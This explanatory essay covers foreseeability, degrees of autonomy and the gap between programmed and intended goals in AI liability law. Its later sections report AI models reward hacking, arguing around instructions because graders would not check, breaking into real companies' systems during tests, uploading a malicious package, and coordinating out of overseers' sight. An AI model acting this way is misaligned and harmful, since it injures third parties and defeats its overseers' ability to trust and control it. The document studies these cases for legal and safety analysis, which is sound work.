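# Foreseeability and programmed versus intended goals in regulating autonomous systems

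## What do foreseeability, autonomy, programmed goals and intended goals mean?

Autonomous systems are machines that act on information they gather and process themselves, without a human directing each act. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When such a machine injures someone, lawyers and regulators can face two problems that were less common with older machinery. Nobody may have chosen or predicted the harmful act, and the machine may have pursued exactly the objective people gave it without producing the result they wanted. These problems affect who pays, who is punished and what safety rules can require in advance, because much of accident law ties responsibility to what a person could foresee, and much of criminal law ties it to what a person intended.

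The legal researcher Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's thermostats, kitchen appliances and electric stove. While the resident sleeps, the agent switches on the stove, something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose also that a company (the developer) built and trained the agent, a landlord (the deployer) installed it in a rented flat, and the tenant (the user) told it to keep the kitchen at 18 degrees overnight as cheaply as possible. The central heating fails at two in the morning, and the stove is the cheapest source of heat left.

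No engineer predicted that act, but the harm may still have been foreseeable in law. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of the relevant kind. The reasonable person is a standard of ordinary prudence, so a developer is not excused by never having thought about fires. The answer depends heavily on how broadly the kind of harm is described. A fire from an unattended stove is easy to anticipate, but an agent substituting a stove for a broken boiler is much harder to anticipate. Lawyers call the breadth of the description its level of generality.

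Engineers use "unpredictable" differently, to mean that they cannot tell from a system's input what its output will be. The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which much of the later legal writing discusses, Matthew Scherer (2016) is careful to say that AI systems may act unforeseeably "in some sense", since their designers often wanted a machine that could surprise them.

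### Negligence, element by element

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant in a US state court must establish five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. English law requires much the same, though *AI liability*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists four elements, with foreseeability of the loss in place of proximate cause.

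A duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the injured person, and in the United States judges decide whether one exists. Most state courts treat foreseeability as a leading factor in that decision. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, decided in New York in 1928. A railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because she stood outside the zone in which a reasonable person would have seen danger. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a general duty of care and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause. As Abungu recounts, courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have since taken foreseeability out of the duty question. Critics of the older approach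 argued that judges misused foreseeability when deciding duty, and that juries should assess it because it depends so heavily on the facts.

The sleeping tenant's case is easy on either view, because anyone who lets software control a stove can foresee danger to the people in the home. The disagreement matters in harder cases, because if foreseeability is part of duty, a judge can end the claim before a jury hears it.

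Breach is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Juries weigh how likely injury looked beforehand, how severe it could have been, and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand put these factors into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a switch which cuts the stove's power when nobody is in the kitchen costs $20, and that without it one stove in 50,000 will start a fire that does $2 million of harm. The expected loss is $40 a stove, so leaving the switch out is a breach.

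Foreseeability is part of P, which is the probability a reasonable developer would have estimated before the fire, using the knowledge available then. US courts try to keep hindsight out of this estimate. A failure that no reasonable developer could have imagined adds nothing to P, so the developer need not take even a cheap precaution against it. The exact injury matters little at this stage. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. The friends were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

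The usual test for factual cause is whether the tenant would have escaped injury "but for" the developer's carelessness. Foreseeability plays no part in it. With autonomous systems, the difficulty is proving factual cause. It is simple to show that a cut-off switch would have prevented the fire, but much harder to show that better training would have, because, as A&O Shearman notes, the opacity of these systems can make it difficult or impossible to establish what would otherwise have happened.

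Proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness, is the legal limit on how remote or unexpected a harm may be before the defendant is excused. One test, from a Connecticut court in 1983, is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can therefore fail even against a careless defendant if the type of injury, the chain of events or the identity of the victim was too unusual. The tenant's burns easily meet this test. If the stove had instead overloaded the building's wiring and stopped a dialysis machine two floors up, the developer's lawyers could argue that the harm was too remote. They might also look for a superseding cause, a later event that a court holds sufficient to relieve an earlier careless party of liability. A burglar who stacked newspapers on the stove to start a fire might qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether the agent's own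 behaviour could ever be a superseding cause.

Damage, the last element, is harm of a kind for which courts award compensation. Burns clearly qualify, but purely financial loss is harder to recover. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, English law requires a special relationship for such claims, in which one party has assumed a responsibility to the other.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so the claimant doesn't need to argue about B, P and L. Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, and it focuses on what was wrong with the product rather than how the developer behaved.

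### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Scherer uses law professor David Vladeck's definition of an autonomous machine as one that acts without direct human instruction, based on information it has acquired and analysed itself. Scherer adds that "autonomous" doesn't imply consciousness or self-awareness, and says the same of a machine's "learning" and "experience". The stove case doesn't require the agent to be conscious either.

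Read strictly, though, the definition includes an ordinary thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches on the boiler without anyone's approval. It works better if autonomy is treated as a matter of degree. Simon Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, starts by distinguishing automated functions from autonomous ones. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while the driver stays in charge. An autonomous car makes decisions without input from a driver, and may not have a driver at all.

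The car industry's scale lies between these, running from level zero, where a human does all the driving, to level five, where no human is needed. At level two the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but the human must watch the road. At level three the system watches the road, and the human may look away but must take over when asked. The step from level two to level three matters most for liability, but the distinction can be unclear in practice. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was in theory a level two vehicle. Its safety driver, whom police believed to have been streaming a television show, appears to have treated it as level three. How autonomous a machine is therefore depends partly on how people use it.

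For software agents, Abungu adopts a scale from the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who grade autonomy rather than "agency" to avoid philosophical disputes about intention. A level zero system has no influence on what the program does next. A level one system picks between paths set by humans, and a level two system chooses which tools to use. A level three agent, such as the stove agent, works out how and when to act to meet an overall objective set by a human. A level four agent writes and runs its own code without human prompting.

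The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The Taskforce is a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its July 2026 statement does not bind courts and concerns harm that nobody inflicted deliberately. According to HSF Kramer, the draft explained autonomy as the ability to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance, and listed three features of it: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning in between, and limited user control over the output. The final statement keeps the definition and presents the same three features as the main sources of legal difficulty.

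Scherer's usage describes what the machine does without people, while the Taskforce's describes what people cannot know or control about the machine. The thermostat fits Scherer's usage but not the Taskforce's, since anyone can predict it. An image-reading program that looks for tumours only when a radiologist submits a scan may fit the Taskforce's usage but not Scherer's, because it waits for an instruction every time, yet its reasoning may be opaque and its errors hard to anticipate. The Taskforce's usage suits a court better because it identifies the features that make a claim hard to prove. But it could also cause confusion. Because it builds unpredictability into the meaning of AI, a defendant might argue that harm from AI is unforeseeable by definition. The Taskforce does not argue this, and expects developers or deployers to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were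 unforeseeable.

### Three senses of "goal"

Scherer doubts that regulators could use the word "goal" to define AI, because in ordinary speech a goal is an intention, and whether a machine can intend anything is a metaphysical question. If a goal is merely an end that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. Distinguishing three things that the word can refer to makes it usable.

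The programmed goal is the objective a system is given in code, a training reward or an instruction. In the stove case, it is a kitchen at 18 degrees for the least money. The intended goal is the outcome the designers or operators wanted when they gave the system that objective. In the stove case, it is a flat in which the tenant could sleep warm and wake up unharmed. The tenant left safety out of the instruction because a person would not have needed to be told. The agent met the programmed goal but defeated the intended one when it switched on the stove.

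The learned goal is what a trained system actually tends to pursue, and it may match neither the programmed goal nor the intended one. Suppose the developer trained the agent in simulated homes and rewarded it for the true temperature of the room. If the sensor matched the room temperature in every one of those homes, nothing in training separated warming the room from warming the sensor, and the agent might learn to raise the sensor's reading. In a flat where the sensor hangs above the stove, it would then run the burner underneath and leave the far side of the kitchen cold, which fails even the programmed goal. A badly worded objective could lead the agent to turn on the same stove, but here the mistake lies in the range of the training. A court looking for carelessness would have to examine different decisions by different people in each case.

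This is why the word "programmed" should be used carefully. Scherer wrote in 2016 that initial programming determines an AI's objectives and governs any later change to them. This is roughly right for software that people write line by line, and an expert witness can find the objective in the source code. For most current systems, developers instead write a training procedure and a way of scoring results, and the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until high-scoring behaviour becomes common. Chesterman describes machine learning as a computer's ability to improve without specific programming, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which received only the rules of the board game Go and developed strategies that no human player can beat.

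Scherer's sentence is still true in a weak sense, because the developers' code started everything that followed. But it no longer implies that anyone wrote down the resulting tendencies or could find them by reading the code. Investigators have to infer a learned goal from tests of behaviour, and the inference may be wrong. According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce's draft acknowledges that in a negligence case, a court may struggle to judge whether developers programmed software with reasonable care if it developed through processes that are opaque even to them.

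A system's goals matter most when people cannot control the system. Scherer defines a loss of local control as occurring when the humans legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control as occurring when no human can. If the tenant's phone app freezes but a neighbour can still reach the fuse box, only local control is lost. According to Scherer, even a loss of general control need not endanger the public as long as the system's objectives match the public's.

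### Before and after the harm

Ex ante legal measures apply before harm occurs, and ex post measures apply afterwards. A regulation that forbids the sale of stove-controlling agents without a cut-off switch is ex ante, as is a licence or a compulsory safety test. The tenant's lawsuit is ex post. Both kinds of measure can prevent harm, since a developer that expects to pay damages for fires has a reason to fit the switch even without a regulation. But a regulator writing a safety rule must think of a hazard before it has harmed anyone, while a court considers a fire that has already happened and must work out what a reasonable developer would have thought beforehand.

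Scherer's article covers foreseeability and control along with a third subject, institutional competence, meaning how well suited legislatures, agencies and courts are, relative to one another, to make a given decision. The three are connected because a court that waits for harm may find that nobody could have foreseen it and nobody can now stop it. For such cases, another institution has to decide in advance what developers must do, and it has to know enough to decide well.

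## Why do autonomous systems act in ways their makers did not expect?

A machine can surprise its makers for several reasons, and developers can do much more about some than others. One is a badly specified goal, as in the stove case. Even when the goal is sound, surprises can come from how the machine searches for answers, the conditions it encounters after release, how hard it is to inspect, and how it interacts with other machines.

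### Search and experience

People who must decide quickly tend to stop at the first option that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A computer can examine far more options in the same time, including ones that an expert would immediately dismiss. Scherer's example is chess programs, which sometimes play moves that go against the basic principles of human strategy. Scherer quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who attributes such moves to calculating speed and a lack of "hang-ups about the right way to play chess", rather than to creativity.

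Scherer's other example is C-Path, a machine learning program for analysing breast cancer. Pathologists already suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, along with the cancer cells might help them predict a patient's outcome. In a large study published in 2011, C-Path found that the stroma predicted outcomes better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Sunayana Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) credits the same distance from human habits for the success of AlphaGo, which beat the human champion at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

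Some systems also change after they leave the developer. Scherer points out that the behaviour of a learning system depends partly on its later experience, which even a careful designer can neither control nor predict. This is less true of most current language models, because developers fix their parameters before release. But agents built on these models often have a memory, and they can review their results and adjust their plans, as Abungu notes. Two copies of one agent could therefore behave differently after a month in different homes.

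In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude stocked cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. Rane cites this as something no human shopkeeper would do. According to Anthropic, it began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube and others then ordered metal items. Someone who tested the model before the shop opened could hardly have guessed that customers would ask for this.

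The people around a system adapt too. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) describes SepsisWatch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that ranks patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses there made a habit of opening a patient's full record before calling a doctor about a warning. This probably made the tool's errors less dangerous, but a test of the software alone would not have revealed the habit.

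### Opacity and unfamiliar inputs

Developers cannot easily find surprises early by inspecting a modern neural network once it is built, because it turns inputs into outputs through billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks perform simple tasks. In large ones, according to Abungu, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it has no single meaning. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem either, because in experiments cited by Rane, language models gave persuasive explanations that did not match the real causes of their answers.

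Because of this opacity, a fault can go unnoticed until an unfamiliar input exposes it. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed good at recognising wolves. Most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow. Such a program will pass tests that use similar photographs but fail on a wolf in a green field.

An input can be unfamiliar to a machine but familiar to people. The software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 did not account for jaywalking, according to federal investigators. City drivers regularly see pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, so the developers could have found this gap by listing ordinary road situations. By contrast, common sense would not have suggested C-Path's result.

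### Interaction between systems

Programs that behave acceptably on their own can cause trouble when they interact. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a large investment fund. It was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

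High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program sold more when volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then tripled the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, it would try to sell 2,700, even though outside demand had not grown. An automatic five-second pause in trading interrupted the fall, and prices began to recover.

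Other accounts place more weight on different causes, including fake orders from a trader in London. But according to the regulators, the fund's program followed a simple rule that its owner understood, and the danger came from how other firms' programs would respond to it. The same thing could now happen within a single product. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can start a team of sub-agents and coordinate their work on one task. Abungu warns that individually safe actions can cause harm in combination, and that each new sub-agent adds another point of failure.

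### Intending a capacity without intending the act

Scherer observes that unexpected solutions are much of what makes AI attractive, so designers have an economic incentive to build systems that can produce them. Paradoxically, the designers of a system may have intended it to act in ways they could not foresee, yet not have intended the particular act that hurt someone.

A developer can intend a system to act in unexpected ways without intending any particular act, just as a lottery organiser intends that somebody will win without intending that any particular person will. But the developer of a general-purpose agent has no list of every possible act, whereas the organiser has a list of every ticket. How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Scherer noted in 2016 that a chess program might make an unexpected move but was still only playing chess. An agent that can operate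 a stove and spend money can go wrong in many more ways, because somebody chose to give it that access.

### Predicting an instance and predicting a rate

A person can predict how often tasks of some kind will go wrong (a rate) without being able to predict which particular task will (an instance). A motor insurer, for example, can estimate how many customers will crash next year but cannot say which ones.

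Suppose that an agent makes a harmful error once in 10,000 tasks, and that people give it a million tasks a year. The expected number of harmful errors is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

If the errors are independent, there will be between about 80 and 120 of them in 95 years out of 100, and a year without any is practically impossible. But nobody could identify beforehand even one of the hundred or so tasks where an error will occur.

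A small trial is unlikely to reveal this. If one task in 10,000 causes a harmful error, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no worse than one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error. These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely because every copy of a system shares the same flaws. A cold night with a power cut could trigger the same mistake in thousands of homes at once. The long-run average might still be 100 errors a year, but some years would be far worse than others.

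Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast rare failures from small tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in many thousands of attempts, so they estimated the probability p that the model would comply with each request instead of just recording whether it did. They concentrated on the requests with the highest probabilities, which often account for most of the risk. When they converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), the highest scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of requests.

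In one set of experiments, the requests sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their misuse tests, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives people false reassurance. The forecasts also depend on which requests happen to be in the test, and they assume that the public will later make similar ones.

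This method is also limited in a way that matters for accident law, because someone has to choose which behaviour to count. A developer could use it to estimate how often a home agent leaves a burner on unattended, but only after thinking to look for unattended burners. The method can't reveal kinds of failure that developers haven't imagined.

### What developers can know in advance

Rane's account of what is foreseeable about AI behaviour mostly describes general tendencies. A system will reproduce patterns in its training data, including human prejudices and unexplained quirks. Ordinary users will fail to anticipate its mistakes, because fluent people usually have good sense and users expect the same of machines. Developers are better able to anticipate them, because they have the time and computing power to explore a system's behaviour and enough experience to expect surprises. Each trained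 model is different, so testing is the only way to find out what it has learned. The paradox in the title is that developers are best placed to foresee harm but currently have the least incentive to look for it. Rane concludes that developers of closed systems should have a duty to test them thoroughly and publish what they find.

This seems right about users, but it may give developers too much credit. In the stove case, perhaps only the landlord knows that the boiler often fails in winter, and extensive testing by the developer would not reveal that.

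Rane also says that the same input can produce different outputs, and that the hardware AI systems run on makes this unavoidable. The legal scholar Daria Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, disagrees, saying that current machine learning gives the same output for the same input if all relevant conditions are the same. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a condition. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips do many additions at once, in an order that can vary, and many language models also choose their words partly at random. Kim is right that engineers could hold all of this constant, though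 the system would usually run slower. They normally don't, so users can get different outputs from the same input, as Rane says. Even a system that always gives the same output for the same input can give an answer that no one expected the first time.

### Are opacity and unpredictability choices?

Selbst and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to abstraction, a basic technique of computer science. Programmers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, so people can use it without knowing how it works inside. For example, if the maker of a coffee machine specifies filtered water and the user pours in tap water, the bad coffee is the user's fault. If the maker just specifies water, the user can reasonably blame the machine.

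On this view, a developer who decides what to include in a component also makes a claim about who is responsible for what and what each person ought to know. Selbst and colleagues want courts to examine such claims rather than accept them without noticing. They imagine a cancer-detection program trained only on evenly lit images. A doctor uses an image with a bright light in it, the program misses a tumour, and the patient dies. If the developers had specified evenly lit images, the lighting would look like the doctor's responsibility, but if they had asked only for images, the doctor would have had no reason to worry about it.

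Abungu accepts this argument and adds that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' "abstraction choices". Developers could use decision trees or written rules, which people can follow step by step, but they choose large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries out strategies and receives a score, developers decide how to score it and deliberately leave the strategy open.

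One objection is that unpredictability comes from the difficulty of the tasks and the limits of human knowledge. Abungu replies that developers choose to work at that level of complexity and could reduce the problem by giving it more attention. In Abungu's view, AI companies that invest in interpretability research are trying to fix a problem their own priorities created. Building systems this way may be common across the industry, but courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

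These replies leave open whether the developer had a realistic alternative. Abungu concedes that more transparent models are often less accurate or harder to scale. If the only predictable system would have been useless, saying that the developer chose an unpredictable one means little. It is fairer to ask whether an equally useful but more predictable system was available, and the answer varies a great deal.

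No one could build a champion chess program and predict all its moves, since anyone who could predict them could play as well as the program. No decision tree can write software or draft a research paper. Medical risk scores support Abungu's argument better. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a model doctors could read predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death about as accurately as opaque models did. Doctors could see that it rated patients with asthma at lower risk than others, apparently because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on an opaque model might have sent those patients home.

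Developers can often make a system more predictable without making it more transparent. The cancer program could have rejected unevenly lit images. The stove agent could have used the same neural network to plan the night's heating but needed a person's approval before using the burner, and the tenant would have lost almost nothing. So the argument from abstraction choices is a fairly weak criticism of large neural networks in general, but a much stronger criticism of what developers let them control.

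Kim objects to the terms used throughout the debate. The European Commission's studies of AI liability treated autonomy, opacity and limited predictability as features of the technology that make claims hard to prove. In Kim's view, such language suggests that AI causes harm by itself and obscures the role of the people who made the decisions. When a machine "learns", a computer is fitting a numerical function to data, and its "decisions" are calculated probabilities. If a self-driving car leaves the road, the explanation lies in its input and its parameters, which came from the model, data and training procedure that people selected. Human control still exists, and the difficulty for the law is its "dispersion" among many people.

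This corrective is useful but limited, because an engineer who knows that the training data produced a fault may still not know which of millions of examples to change. Kim also stressed in 2023 that large language models only generate likely sequences of words. That is less reassuring now that developers have connected these models to other software, where a sequence of words can be a command to light a stove.

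Kim and Abungu both attribute machines' unpredictable behavior to human decisions, but Abungu focuses mainly on the developer, while Kim expects to find many contributors. The stove fire fits Kim's description better, because the stove would probably have stayed off if the developer, the landlord or the tenant had decided differently.

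## How can a system pursue its programmed goal and defeat the intended one?

People usually give a machine a goal that stands in for what they want, because what they want is too vague or too long to write down. In the stove case, the programmed goal was to reach 18 degrees cheaply, and this was a good enough substitute for a safe and comfortable night until the boiler broke.

Scherer takes an extreme version of this problem from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They imagine a machine that scores every possible outcome using a rule called a utility function, then picks the action with the highest expected score. Suppose its designers want to minimise human suffering, so they make each outcome's score the negative of the total suffering in it. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so every outcome with living people scores below zero. An outcome with no people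 scores zero, the highest possible score, so the machine's best action is to kill everyone as soon as possible. The machine has calculated correctly, but a person given the same order would know not to take it literally.

A more intelligent machine may understand an order properly and still not do what was intended. Scherer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that an AI "could know exactly what we meant and yet be indifferent". Similarly, a salesman on commission may know that a customer doesn't need the extended warranty and still try to sell it.

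When Bostrom wrote this in 2014, no machine understood ordinary language well enough to test it. Current models do, and they often write out their reasoning before they act. In September 2026 Anthropic published examples from the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one, the model wrote that restarting a program by force was technically a violation of its instructions, but that the grading covered only the final state of the files. Anthropic's classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of the model's training episodes, depending on the stage of training, for arguing its way around a constraint it had recognised. In about two-fifths of those episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for compliance. "Indifferent" is too strong for these models, which sometimes do stop when they recognise that people would object. But Bostrom was right that a system that understands an instruction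 won't necessarily follow its purpose.

### An agent that closes tickets

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints, each of which opens a ticket. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but that is hard to measure, so it gives the agent one point for every ticket it closes. In an hour, the agent can solve 6 problems, each worth +10 to customers, or close 60 tickets without solving anything, each worth −2 because the customer has to start again.

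| How the agent spends the hour | Reward | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 6 problems | 6 | 6 × 10 = +60 |
| Closing 60 unsolved tickets | 60 | 60 × −2 = −120 |

An agent that maximises its reward will close the 60 tickets because doing so earns ten times as much reward, even though it leaves customers 180 points worse off than they could have been. This requires no malfunction or ill will on the agent's part.

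The company might not notice the flaw for a long time. If an early version of the agent could close only 5 unsolved tickets an hour but could solve 6, it would earn more by solving them, and the company would conclude that the reward worked. If an upgrade then let the agent close tickets in bulk, the same reward would lead it to close them without helping the customers.

The obvious repair is a penalty of c points whenever a customer reopens a ticket. If half of the customers with unsolved problems do so, closing 60 of them earns

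60 − 30c

With a penalty of 1 point per reopened ticket, closing unsolved tickets earns 30 points, which still beats the 6 points for honest work. With a penalty of 2, it earns zero, so the agent does better by solving problems. But the agent can influence how many customers reopen their tickets, perhaps by sending replies that make the option hard to find. If the share of tickets reopened falls from 50% to 40%, closing unsolved tickets earns 60 − 48 = 12 points, which again beats honest work. The company could fix that too, but only if it anticipates the problem.

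The agent also gets no reward for passing a difficult ticket to a human colleague, so its training doesn't encourage it to do this, even when it can't solve the problem and passing it on may be the best option.

### Where the goal goes wrong

The ticket agent is an example of a specification gap, a difference between what people meant and what they specified. The company wanted the agent to solve problems but specified its goal as closing tickets, so a system that met the specification perfectly would still do harm.

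A training gap is a difference between what people specified and what the system learned. The stove agent, for example, learned to warm the sensor instead of the room. Suppose the company corrects its reward so that its agent earns a point only when a problem is really solved, but trains the agent on simulated customers whose problems all go away after a restart. The agent may learn to recommend a restart to everybody, including a customer whose bill is wrong. That answer would earn no points, but the agent never encountered a case in training where a restart didn't solve the problem.

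An instruction gap is a difference between what the developer wants a system to do and what the operator tells it to do. The ticket agent's developer may have trained it to be candid with customers, while the shop that deploys it tells it to clear the queue by six o'clock. The shop might also want candour but have forgotten to say so, or it might prefer a clear queue. In the second case the two intended goals conflict, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent defeated "the" intended goal. EU law separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose for a related reason, and that wording matters most for rules made in advance.

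Each gap is found in a different way. Anyone can look for a specification gap by reading the target and imagining a system that did nothing but meet it. Finding a training gap requires testing the system under conditions that differ from those in training. Finding an instruction gap requires comparing what the developer intended with what the operator wrote, and often no single person has seen both.

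### A rule that engineers wrote themselves

Specification gaps also occur in conventional software. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The pull-over was a programmed response. A car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another one, so Cruise's software moved it out of the way. In the recall notice it filed for 950 cars the following month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the lane when it should have stayed still.

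The failure was partly a factual error rather than a flaw in the goal, since the software was wrong about what the car had hit. But the rule also let the car act on that error and drive off before any person had confirmed that the way was clear. A driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would have got out and looked. The rule used leaving the lane as a proxy for preventing further injury, and the two nearly always go together. Cruise estimated that, without a software fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing was unlikely to expose such a rare conflict, but an engineer could have found it by asking when a car should not move after a crash.

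Once Cruise's engineers knew about the problem, they could find the responsible part of the software and change it, but nobody could do that with the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

### Models that went after the answers

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the models were trying to get the solution to ExploitGym, an internal cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and said they went to "extreme lengths" to get the solution. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

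The people who run a test value correct answers only as evidence of ability. A model that copies the answers gets the score but makes it useless as a measure of ability, much as the ticket agent closes a complaint without solving it. In this case, the model also harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Its more detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job. It also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The ticket agent faces such a task whenever it can't solve a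 problem and earns nothing for handing it over.

The models also influenced one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluation organisation's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. OpenAI had assigned the tasks but had not designed this way of working on them.

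Anthropic's assessment covers four other incidents, in which its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to retrieve. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

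The models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The instructions had never specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The problem seems to have been largely a gap in the instructions, and a clearer instruction would probably have helped.

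Better wording would have helped less in the case of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record to make the simulation less believable, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

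In July, Anthropic said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. Because the models caused harm while trying to do what they had been asked to do, these cases support Russell and Norvig's argument better than they support fears of machines with secret plans.

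### Does the initial programming decide?

Scherer's claim that initial programming determines a machine's objectives describes Cruise's software well. Trained models are a harder case, and Anthropic's experiments allow a fairly direct test of whether the claim holds for them.

Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. In one task, Anthropic made success impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Researchers then ran the models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and a grading model scored how biased their reasoning was, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. Both later models started from the midway copy, and the different selection of training tasks produced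 their different tendencies.

In a second experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a task that no model could complete honestly. None of the eight standard models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. The sample was small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, but the difference from the standard models is clear. This suggests that learning to exploit flawed scoring in training can lead a model to much more serious acts in a different setting.

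Behaviour can also shift after training, with no change to the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. To create a specification gap, Vaid told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of these agents, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

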